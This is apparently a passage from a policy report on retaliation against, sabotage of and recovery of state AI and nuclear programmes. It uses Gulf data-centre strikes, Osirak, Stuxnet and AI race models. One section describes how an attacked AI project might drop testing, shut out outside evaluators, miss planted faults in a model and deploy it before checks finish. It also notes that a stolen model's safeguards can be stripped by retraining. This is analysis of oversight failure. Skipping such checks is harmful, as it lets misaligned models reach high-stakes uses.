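Iran struck Amazon's data centres in response to the bombing of Iran in general, and nobody had sabotaged an Iranian AI project. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, according to the Fars news agency, Iran targeted the Bahrain site to learn how the data centres supported enemy forces. Yet Amazon says that a drone damaged that site by striking close by, while the two sites in the UAE took direct hits. Iran may have aimed at the Bahrain site and missed, or may have damaged it by accident and claimed a success.

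The hits in the UAE look deliberate. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* considers this highly likely, because Iran had been hitting Gulf targets fairly precisely and a data centre is very large. The paper considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these particular buildings. The American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's model Claude, but as Kahn notes, nobody has shown that the strikes interrupted any of it.

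RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to damage the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, hurt companies on which the American stock market depends, and make ordinary people feel the war. The Tasnim news agency afterwards published a list of "legitimate targets" that fits this explanation. It named the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia, whether or not they did any military work.

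Either the surviving leadership or a junior commander could have chosen the targets. RUSI thinks this makes little difference to the strategic effect, but it matters a good deal to anyone negotiating an end to such strikes, because they need to know who can call them off.

The strikes damaged buildings, cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. But two days later, the Associated Press report *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) described the disruption as localised and limited compared with Amazon's past software failures, some of which had spread worldwide.

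That assessment later changed. The table lists Amazon's successive statements about the damage, as reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026).

| Date (2026) | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Direct hits on two data centres | Damage to one from a strike nearby |
| April | Services still disrupted | A second zone fails, taking the whole region offline |
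| 15 September | Data held only in one of three zones is beyond recovery; work continues on the other two | Data held only in this region is beyond recovery |
| Next update from Amazon | "In the coming months" | Early 2027 |

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three zones that can take over if another fails. Chan reports that the zones are separated but within 100 kilometres of each other. At that distance, a fire or power cut should affect only one zone, but attacks in a single war can easily reach all of Bahrain. Amazon said the damage there had exceeded what its design could withstand.

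Most customers had moved elsewhere before the losses became permanent, often by using backups. Those who kept their only copy of their data at an affected site lost it. Early damage reports are a poor basis for choosing a response. A government that relied on the reports of 3 March would have sized its response to a temporary outage, but some of the losses proved permanent.

### The threat to Stargate UAE

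In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first phase of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE is much closer to an AI project than Amazon's cloud sites are. G42, an Emirati company controlled by the country's national security adviser, leads the campus, and the American partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

The video included a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that two people told Reuters the map was accurate, although the location, near an air base that hosts American troops, had not been public. As of early December, no Iranian strike on the campus is publicly known.

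Even so, the threat and the earlier strikes seem to have changed the plan. The original design put 5 gigawatts of computing on a single site of 26 square kilometres. Reuters' sources said in September that the UAE would now probably spread the computing across the country, with air defences and some buildings underground. The first phase, a $30 billion cluster of 1 gigawatt, would still go ahead at the original site, with extra protection.

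G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. Both statements fit the sources' account, since builders can finish the first phase while officials revise the plans for the rest. Reuters could not determine how close the UAE was to a decision, or how much the changes would add to the cost or the schedule.

So far, Iran seems to have changed where companies build more than whether they build. In June, Combs (2026), in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, reported that experts did not expect the big technology companies to leave the Gulf. A UAE newspaper has some reason to report this prominently. Spending commitments are better evidence, and in September Microsoft promised to spend more than $10 billion on AI infrastructure in the Middle East by 2030, according to the Chinese newspaper Global Times (2026).

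A threat can raise insurance costs even if no attack follows. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the price of insuring data centres in the Gulf has been rising, though it gives no figure. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose an insurer puts the chance of losing a $30 billion site at 0.1 per cent a year. It has to charge $30 million a year to break even. If a war and a convincing video raise its estimate to 2 per cent, it has to charge $600 million. A real bill should be smaller, because drones would rarely destroy a whole campus, but the owner would have to pay it every year for as long as the threat seemed real.

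### Mohsen Rezaei's warnings

Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, turned the March strikes into an explicit policy in October, when he threatened to attack "cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites in the region" if intense fighting resumed (Fortune, *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities*, 2026). Ukraine was carrying out similar attacks that weekend on Yandex's data centres in Russia.

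On 30 November he told CNN that Iran would attack the data centres American companies were building in the Middle East if the United States went back to war. He said the attacks would cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (quoted in Cook (2026), *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). According to Global Times, he expected the crisis to be worse than the crash of 1929.

The computing at risk is far too small to cause a crash by itself. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, due to start this year, equal about 0.4 per cent of the 56 gigawatts of data-centre power that Everlyn and colleagues estimate for the United States. Even the finished first phase would equal less than 2 per cent. A crash would require investors to panic about much more than the buildings Iran had hit, perhaps because they concluded that no AI data centre was safe. That could happen, but the March strikes did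 not cause a crash, and Iran could not count on one.

Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London quoted by Global Times, thinks Rezaei's warning should be taken seriously and is partly meant to make Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha argue against another American attack. He doubts it will reverse the Gulf's plans for AI, but expects it to change their cost and location.

Unlike the March strikes, which punished an attack that had already happened, the warnings are conditional, so Gulf rulers know what they would have to prevent.

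### Where the conflict stands

As of 6 December, the talks had stalled. CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that Rezaei's council has seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz and calls them non-negotiable. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said there was no trust but diplomacy was still possible. A British shipping monitor recorded six incidents involving tankers between 4 and 6 December and classed five as attacks.

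American forces had turned back or diverted at least 163 vessels under the blockade and guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months. President Trump said the blockade was working, so he didn't need to resume the bombing or make a deal.

An Israeli attack may come first. Israel's caretaker prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, has asked for American approval to strike Iran again. Trump wants him to wait until Israel has a new government, and said new strikes would "make sense" then. Rezaei's condition was that the United States return to war. If Israel attacked with American help, Iran would have to decide whether that met the condition, and the Gulf states would have to guess what Iran would decide.

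### Whether widening the war helped Iran

The best evidence that Iran's strikes on undefended targets worked is that the United States has not returned to bombing Iran as heavily as in March. Gulf rulers may have privately asked for this restraint, which would leave little sign in the public record. But the reported reasons for Trump's caution are Israel's unfinished coalition talks, the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections and the price of energy.

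Oil is also a more likely source of pressure than data centres. RUSI itself says that Iran imposed economic costs mainly by closing the strait. Even that pressure had eased by late August, when Fortune (2026) reported that traffic was recovering, especially along the coast of Oman. Attacks on ships increased again after Washington rejected an Iranian proposal in September.

The evidence of a backlash is somewhat stronger. The UAE had already agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. It responded to the strikes by planning air defences for the campus and continuing with the same American partners, which gives it more reason to want American protection. Saudi Arabia has suffered worse attacks. In October the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, attacked Riyadh's international airport on several days, killing 12 people in one attack. The Associated Press judged that this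 complicated efforts to stop the war between Iran and the United States. The Houthis have their own quarrel with Saudi Arabia, so Iran may not have wanted the attacks, but it was unlikely to win Saudi sympathy while they continued.

Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres did not protect its own. On 11 March, ten days later, a strike hit a data centre belonging to Bank Sepah, the country's largest bank, which pays the salaries of the armed forces, according to Fortune (2026). This may not have been a reply to the Amazon strikes, because it also fitted an existing campaign against the government's means of control.

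On balance, Iran made investment in the Gulf more expensive but got little identifiable benefit. This case supports Epstein's main objection. Amazon's buildings mattered to Amazon, its customers and two small countries, but not enough to make Washington give up its war aims. Evidence that Gulf governments had talked Trump out of an attack would change this judgement.

Published target lists, maps of foreign sites and threats against named companies are signs that a state is preparing this kind of retaliation. They do not show when an attack will come, since Iran has not yet followed through on the Stargate video or Rezaei's warnings. The retaliation is failing if the threatened countries buy air defences from the state that attacked the AI project, or let that state's forces use more of their territory. It has become more dangerous if groups allied with the retaliating state start choosing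 their own targets, as the Houthis may have done in Riyadh.

### What China has done outside the AI sector

China could widen a conflict by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. It refines most of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, its commerce ministry began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them.

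The ministry did not ban the exports, but it was slow to approve them. In May, Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it had run short of magnets. Manufacturers in Europe and Japan had to cut production too, although their governments had no part in the American tariffs.

In October 2025 China announced much broader rules, which also covered some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Rare-earth exports for advanced chips or for AI with military uses would need case-by-case approval. Ten days earlier, the United States had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklists. The two presidents agreed a truce at the end of the month. Both countries suspended their new rules for a year and the United States lowered some tariffs, but China's April licence requirements stayed in place.

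This horizontal escalation won a concession within weeks. China's target mattered greatly to Washington, which had few other suppliers. China could also ease the pressure by approving licences. It had killed nobody, so American leaders could compromise without having to explain why they were rewarding an attack.

Daly and Schneider (2021), in *Will China Retaliate Against U.S. Chip Sanctions?*, predicted part of this. They expected China to answer chip restrictions asymmetrically because its own chip industry was weak, and listed rare earths among its options. But they thought it would probably make an example of a few companies, since it still needed foreign investment and technology. In 2025 it instead restricted rare-earth exports to the whole world. They also warned that such restrictions would encourage other countries to find new suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a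 stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, and to guarantee it a minimum price.

China is not known to have used these controls in response to sabotage. They would work best as a response to a secret attack on a training run, because Beijing could delay licences without admitting that it had lost anything. The saboteur might guess the reason, but might equally attribute the delays to the latest trade dispute.

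### Volt Typhoon and access that China has not used

Microsoft and the American government link a group of hackers known as Volt Typhoon to the Chinese state. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies reported that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States, and stayed in some for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war, partly because many victims held little worth spying on. China denies any involvement.

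The group is not publicly known to have disrupted anything. The intrusions are well documented, but their purpose is the agencies' judgement, and it is only a possibility that China would use them to retaliate for an attack on an AI project. The table separates what China has done with its main options outside AI from what it might do with them.

| Option | What has happened | What is still a forecast |
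|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth controls | Shortages abroad in 2025, then a truce | Their use in answer to sabotage |
| Access to infrastructure | Long intrusions, according to American agencies | Disruption of American services |
| Chip packaging (the last stage of manufacture) | A temporary ban in October 2025 on exports from a Chinese plant of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker | A wider cut-off, which Daly and Schneider think would also hurt Chinese firms |
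| Merger approvals | Qualcomm dropped its purchase of NXP in 2018 after China withheld approval | Similar treatment of American AI companies |

China has good reasons to save whatever access it still has. Once hackers disrupt a water company, its engineers search all its systems for them, so the same access is unlikely to work twice. If China is keeping this access mainly for a war over Taiwan, as many American officials believe, using it to avenge one ruined training run would waste it. An attack on hospitals or power supplies could also kill people and provoke an armed response. Chinese leaders would be more likely to accept these drawbacks if they believed losing the AI race would be as serious as losing Taiwan.

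## Rebuilding faster and in secret, and what this costs AI safety

An attacked state can rebuild its programme instead of retaliating. It can start at once, because rebuilding requires no proof of who was responsible. This rebuilding, called reconstitution, may restore the old programme or replace it with a larger, better hidden one. If the new programme is also faster, the attack may hasten what the attacker wanted to prevent.

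### Iraq after Osirak

Before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in June 1981, Iraq's nuclear programme had about 400 scientists and $400 million. It later grew to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, according to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005). In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, published after the 1991 Gulf War, the weapons inspectors Davis and Kay (1992) similarly estimated that the programme had 7,000 scientists, 20,000 other workers and a total value of $5 billion to $10 billion.

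Three months after the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could confirm the reactor's destruction while Iraq worked in secret elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet security service, taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their industrial sites.

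Scholars disagree about how much of this the raid caused. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources and concluded that the attack triggered a new, secret weapons programme. It also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Reiter's evidence suggests that Saddam wanted a bomb before the raid. In 1975 Saddam publicly called the purchase of the reactor a first step towards an Arab atomic bomb, and in December 1979 he reportedly ordered his scientists to build one. The two accounts are compatible if Saddam wanted a bomb before 1981 but organised a serious effort to build one only afterwards.

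Jeremy Tamsett thinks the raid worked, a view that Reiter describes and disputes. Tamsett argues that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, and that Iraq hadn't solved the problems of enrichment by 1991. This argument depends heavily on how much plutonium Osirak could have made. A bomb needs at least about 5 kilograms. The CIA expected 1 kilogram a year, the Israelis expected 8, and Tamsett assumed 25. At the CIA's rate, Iraq would have needed five years to make its first bomb, but at Tamsett's it could have made five a year. Reiter adds that French technicians at the site would have noticed any diversion, and that France would then have cut off the fuel.

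Even the enlarged programme had not produced a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted it. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was still 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one. The number of scientists had grown more than seventeenfold, but the work did not speed up in proportion. Scientists were afraid to admit failure to Saddam, so poor projects ran on for years. The evidence that the raid made the programme bigger and more secret is fairly strong. It is much harder to say whether the raid brought Iraq closer to a bomb by 1991, because that depends on what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor and inspectors watching it.

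Braut-Hegghammer's International Security policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A state that has barely started may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild sooner and has influential people at home who want it to. According to the brief, there had arguably been only three limited attacks on nuclear infrastructure by 2011 (in Norway during the Second World War, Iraq and Syria), so this is a plausible hypothesis rather than an established pattern. If it holds for AI, the leading projects are the most likely to recover quickly.

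### Iran after Stuxnet

Stuxnet broke roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Albright and colleagues found that Iran's production of low-enriched uranium nevertheless rose significantly around the same time, between November 2009 and February 2010, and stayed at the higher level for months. Production was still far below what the centrifuges were designed to achieve. Iran also had to feed in more uranium for each kilogram it produced, and six groups of 164 centrifuges were still idle in August 2010.

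Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) looked at the same kind of data and found no setback. She concedes growth might otherwise have been faster, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*. But she thinks Iran may have gained from the attack overall, because it became more careful about protecting its plants, while foreigners believed the programme was crippled and left it to progress quietly.

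Jon Lindsay takes a position between the two. The Cato Institute quotes his view that Stuxnet at best produced "only a temporary slow-down" and notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. This tenfold rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because a stock keeps growing even when production slows. The two totals give only an average increase of about 1,490 kilograms a year, which is too coarse to show whether production slowed in the winter of 2009–10.

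All three could accept the same output figures and still disagree about how much Iran would have produced without the worm. Iran was installing new centrifuges throughout 2009, which could have hidden damage. None of the three has shown that Stuxnet made Iran enrich faster. Barzashka's claim of a net benefit to Iran relies on Iranian caution and foreign complacency, which are harder to measure than enrichment output.

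### Natanz in April 2021

On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged many centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel. Two days later it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, and it began within the week. It had never before gone above 20 per cent, a level it had resumed that January, less than six weeks after assassins killed its leading nuclear weapons scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Enrichment gets easier as the uranium becomes purer, so going from 60 per cent to weapons grade, about 90 per cent, takes much less work than reaching 60 per cent.

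President Hassan Rouhani presented the decision as a response to the attack. It was also useful in the talks on reviving the 2015 nuclear agreement, which had opened in Vienna a few days before the explosion. Iran may have already prepared the step and used the sabotage as an occasion to take it.

Iran used the surviving equipment to make a more dangerous material, uranium enriched to 60 per cent. It could start before repairing the plant because it needed only a small number of working centrifuges. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of this uranium, and Israel and the United States gave the stockpile as one of their main reasons for bombing Iran.

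### Yandex's move

Yandex responded to the Ukrainian strikes by moving its three supercomputers to undisclosed sites, which The Moscow Times described as more secure. A source close to the company told Meduza that the machines work independently, so they can be in different places. This made them much easier to disperse than a single large cluster.

Moving the three ageing supercomputers probably made them safer, but there is no sign that it sped up Yandex's AI work. They were also far less to move than the hundreds of thousands of chips in a leading American data centre.

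### When an attack makes a project finish sooner

Suppose a project is 24 months from its goal and an attack sets it back 6 months. At the old pace, it now has 30 months of work left. If the attack leads the state to work 1.25 times as fast, the project still finishes in 24 months. If the state works faster than that, the project finishes sooner than it would have without the attack. At 1.5 times the old pace, it takes 20 months.

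In general, with *R* months of work left and *L* months lost, the attack backfires if the new pace exceeds

1 + *L* / *R*

times the old one. A state also needs time to approve money and hire people. The last column of the table assumes that it works at the old pace for six months before it speeds up.

| Months left before the attack | Months lost | Break-even pace, starting at once | Break-even pace, starting after six months |
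|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6 | 1.13 times | 1.14 times |
| 24 | 6 | 1.25 times | 1.33 times |
| 12 | 6 | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 6 | 6 | 2 times | Impossible |

A state can recover most easily from an early attack, because it has years to make up the loss. Recovery is much harder if the attack comes shortly before the state reaches its goal, but by then the project may be well defended and the state more ready to fight for it.

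Spending more on research speeds it up, but less than proportionately. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of competing AI companies, assumes that the speed of research rises with the square root of the compute it uses. On that assumption, a project would need about 56 per cent more research compute than it had before the attack to go 1.25 times as fast.

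The same assumption makes destruction less effective. In Gan's model, a lab takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With half as much research compute throughout, it takes about 22 months, so an attacker that permanently halved a project's research compute would delay it by only about four months. This result depends on the project's compute doubling every six months, and an attack that also stopped the supply of new chips would do much more damage.

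### Chips, power and hiding places

Chip supply is probably the tightest limit on rebuilding, especially for Russia and China, which face export controls on chips. An American project could recover more easily, as long as factories in Taiwan kept producing them.

A government in a hurry, however, can take chips from other companies or from the project's own customers instead of waiting for new ones. In Gan's baseline, a lab uses 50 per cent of its compute for research on more capable models, 45 per cent for customers and 5 per cent for safety research. If the lab stopped serving customers, it could lose 45 per cent of its compute and still do as much of this research as before. If it also took the safety researchers' share, it could lose half. Reallocating compute in this way is the closest AI equivalent to Iran's decision of April 2021, and it could happen within days.

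Power is harder to redirect. A site with 100,000 leading AI chips needs roughly 150 megawatts, and the owner may wait years for a new grid connection of that size. Such a site is also harder to hide than a centrifuge plant, which can fit in a tunnel and uses fairly little electricity. A large data centre, such as Huawei's at Horinger, needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see.

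A state could instead spread its chips over many smaller sites, as the UAE reportedly plans to do. But chips working on one training run constantly exchange results, and long distances slow this down. Newer methods let sites work separately for a while before combining their results, though this is less efficient. Other work is easier to spread out. For example, researchers can test small ideas at one site while thousands of copies of a finished model write code at others. A state therefore loses less by dispersing its chips when AI research depends more on such copies.

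### What surviving or stolen weights save

A project that would have lost six months may lose only one if its engineers have a copy of the model weights from a month before the attack and enough chips elsewhere. The break-even pace in the example above then falls from 1.25 to 1.04 times the old pace, so even a slight increase in effort could make the attack backfire. The surviving model can also help write the code for its successor while builders replace the data centre.

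A state can also replace what it has lost by stealing a rival's model weights. This saves it the cost of a training run, and using a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. But the state may not get the data and methods needed to train the next version. It may also lack the monitoring tools and test results that the original developer relied on to use the model safely, and it can remove the model's safeguards by training it further. A state that has just lost its own project seems especially likely to use a stolen model before understanding it.

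### What a project in a hurry gives up

A safety margin is the time and effort a developer can spend on testing, alignment and security without losing its place in a race. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. In September, Amodei had called for "pacing the frontier", which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) explains as slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up.

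An American project with the nine-month lead over China that Parekh describes could pause for six weeks and still be seven and a half months ahead. If sabotage first set it back six months, its lead would shrink to three months, and the same pause would use up half of that. Its managers would find the pause much harder to defend, especially to a government that had just taken charge of the project's security.

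Yet the project would need more checking than before, because whoever damaged a training run may also have planted a fault in the model that survived. Engineers would have to examine the model's saved copies, the data and the software before trusting any of them, which would further delay a project that had already lost time.

Testing is the easiest thing to cut, because outsiders can't see which tests a company skipped. The project might then exclude outside evaluators. After sabotage, security officers will suspect everyone with access to the models, and an evaluator who works for someone else is easier to exclude than an engineer. The project may also separate its own teams, which would keep a researcher who finds dangerous behaviour in one model from warning those building the next. The government may also want to use a new model for cyber defence or further AI research before anyone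 has finished checking it. Those are among the uses where a misaligned model can do the most harm.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will promote secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder, and that the United States and China will find it much harder to cooperate on essential safety research. Both problems would presumably get worse if either country sabotaged the other.

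This is all a forecast. Some responses to sabotage would also make AI safer. Better security makes model weights harder to steal, and careful training records help engineers find accidental faults as well as deliberate ones.

### A race model with numbers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how a shrinking lead can make AI more dangerous. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

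Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that at an enmity of 0.4, a team considers a rival's victory 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *Δ*. The rival would then get slightly less than *s* − *Δ*, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. Overtaking is not worth it as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can afford a safety level of

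*s* = *Δ* / *e*,

or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as *e*.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. If sabotage cuts the lead to 0.2 and the leader keeps its safety at 0.8, its rival could win with a safety level of just under 0.6, and would prefer that to the payoff of 0.4 it gets from losing. The leader therefore reduces its safety to 0.4, and the risk of disaster rises to 60 per cent.

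The table applies the formula to other attacks, always starting from a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5.

| Effect of the attack | Who leads afterwards | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader, by 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Costs the leader 0.2 | Leader, by 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Costs the leader 0.4 | Nobody | 0 | 100% |
| Costs the leader 0.8 | Rival, by 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Costs the rival 0.1 | Leader, by 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

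In this model, the most dangerous attack is one that leaves the two teams level. An attack that puts the rival far ahead is no more dangerous than no attack, and attacking the team in second place makes everyone safer.

Sabotage would probably also increase enmity. If the lead falls to 0.2 and enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the risk of disaster is 75 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if enmity stays at 0.5. Even an attack on the second team could therefore increase the risk. Cutting that team's capability by 0.1 would widen the lead to 0.5, but if enmity rose to 0.8, the risk would go from 20 per cent to about 38 per cent.

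The model produces risks as extreme as 0 and 100 per cent, so its numbers shouldn't be taken literally. It assumes that teams choose their level of safety once, that the more capable team always wins, and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Real developers can change course as they learn more, and some precautions make an AI system more useful instead of slowing its development.

### How later work changes the picture

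Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed 338 participants, who played in pairs for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent instead of 60, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk also did not predict their choices.

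Players who fell behind tended to make more unsafe choices, though this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. A rival's unsafe choice had a clearer effect. Among players who were level and had just played safe, it raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 80 per cent. People playing a short game are a poor stand-in for governments, but the results fit the idea that an attacked project would take more risks, particularly if it saw its rival taking them.

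Other models let developers stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose their speed at every moment, and the risk of disaster grows as capabilities get further ahead of safety. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is moderate they may race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster progress on safety and more patience make restraint easier. Sabotage could reduce patience, because a state that fears losing its data centres next year has less reason to wait.

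Secrecy makes restraint harder. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers firms that would each stop if, and only if, their rivals stopped. When they can't reliably tell whether their rivals have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to give up first. An attacked project that moves to hidden sites could cause this problem even if it has slowed down, because its rivals couldn't tell that it had.

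Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that information makes a race more dangerous, but their safest case is one in which teams don't even know their own capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give an average risk of 42 per cent when each team knows both teams' capabilities and 56 per cent when each knows only its own. The latter case is closer to that of a project that hides from its rivals, since it still knows what it has built. At the maximum enmity of 1, the risk is 67 per cent in both cases.

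Bova and colleagues study how developers could lower the stakes by promising to give away part of any enormous profits. In the case above, where sabotage cuts the lead to 0.2, the risk falls from 60 to 28 per cent if the winner has promised half its prize to causes that its rivals consider only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster. States that have just attacked each other may not believe such promises, so they would have to make them before any attack.

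### Whether sabotage buys time for safety

The best safety argument for sabotage is that damaging a reckless project close behind a cautious one lets the cautious one slow down. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this, provided enmity doesn't rise much. Having fewer competitors also helps in Gan's illustrative example, where three racing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, while two take about 28 months with a 53 per cent risk. The risk falls entirely because research is slower, since Gan assumes that two labs at a given speed are as dangerous in total as three.

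In the same model, an agreement to limit all three labs would do far better than removing a competitor, extending the period to 69 months and cutting the risk to 6 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the comparison between cases is more informative than any single figure.

Delaying a project makes AI safer only if somebody uses the time for safety research. In Gan's model, half of normal safety progress needs no dedicated compute, and the other half depends on compute reserved for safety research. If an attack freezes a project's capabilities for six months while its safety research continues as usual, the danger at each later stage falls by about 40 per cent. If the safety research loses all its chips, the danger falls by about 23 per cent, and if it stops altogether, the delay brings no benefit. These figures exclude any danger during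 the six months. Bombing a data centre that capabilities and safety research share therefore reduces the danger less than an agreed pause of the same length.

Developers may also offset part of the safety gain by racing faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if labs kept to their original speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 per cent. Safety work done elsewhere also has to reach whichever project finishes first. If that is the project that was attacked, its developers may be too isolated to learn of the work or too suspicious to trust it.

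A single company's pause seems to delay dangerous capabilities only slightly. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone them by a median of two to three days. Sabotage could cause a longer delay by hitting several projects at once, but that would give several governments a reason to hurry.

Sabotage could make AI safer if it set back a reckless project for a long time and left a cautious one well ahead. It is more likely to do harm if it narrows the leader's margin or if the victim can recover within months. The attacker would have to judge beforehand which project is reckless, and would have an incentive to conclude that its rival's is.

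Early signs of a hurried and secret recovery include emergency orders that give one project the country's chips, large purchases of power equipment for unnamed sites, and leading researchers who stop publishing. Shorter test reports and outside evaluators leaving suggest that the project is giving up its safety margin. The outlook is better if the project delays a release to check its restored models, even though its rival is catching up.

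## Shutting out inspectors and ending transparency

Iran began restricting nuclear inspections more than four years before Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants. On 27 November 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a physicist whom Israel accused of running a secret weapons programme. Two days later, according to Nuclear Engineering International, Iran's parliament voted 232 to 14 for a bill to expand enrichment and limit inspections.

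Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law* judges that the killing probably sped up the law, whose stated aim was to get sanctions lifted. According to a translation in The Iran Primer's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*, it required the government to end all inspections beyond the basic safeguards agreement after two months, unless the other parties to the 2015 nuclear deal restored Iran's banking ties and oil sales. President Hassan Rouhani opposed the bill, but the law made refusing to carry it out a crime. The killers may have wanted to provoke a rash reaction that would stop Joe Biden from reviving the 2015 deal, as the Arms Control Association suggests, and if so, they partly succeeded.

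### What inspectors lost at each step

| Date | What happened | What inspectors lost |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2021 | Iran ends the extra inspections | Visits beyond declared nuclear sites, access to centrifuge workshops, early plans of new plants |
| June 2022 | Iran removes the monitoring equipment installed under the 2015 deal | The record of how many centrifuges Iran had made |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb nuclear sites; the IAEA withdraws its inspectors for safety | All inspections |
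| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation | The legal basis in Iran for routine access |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran ends the Cairo agreement | An agreed way back into the bombed sites |
| 28 February 2026 | A new war begins and the IAEA stops work again | Renewed visits to undamaged sites, except the Bushehr power plant |

The IAEA (2025) says it will never be able to restore its records of Iran's centrifuge production after Iran removed the agency's monitoring equipment in June 2022.

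Inspectors also lost early access to plans for new nuclear plants. Until 2021, Iran had to submit design information as soon as it decided to build one. It then went back to an older rule, under which a state can normally wait until 180 days before the plant receives nuclear material. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel started bombing. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network there, but the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

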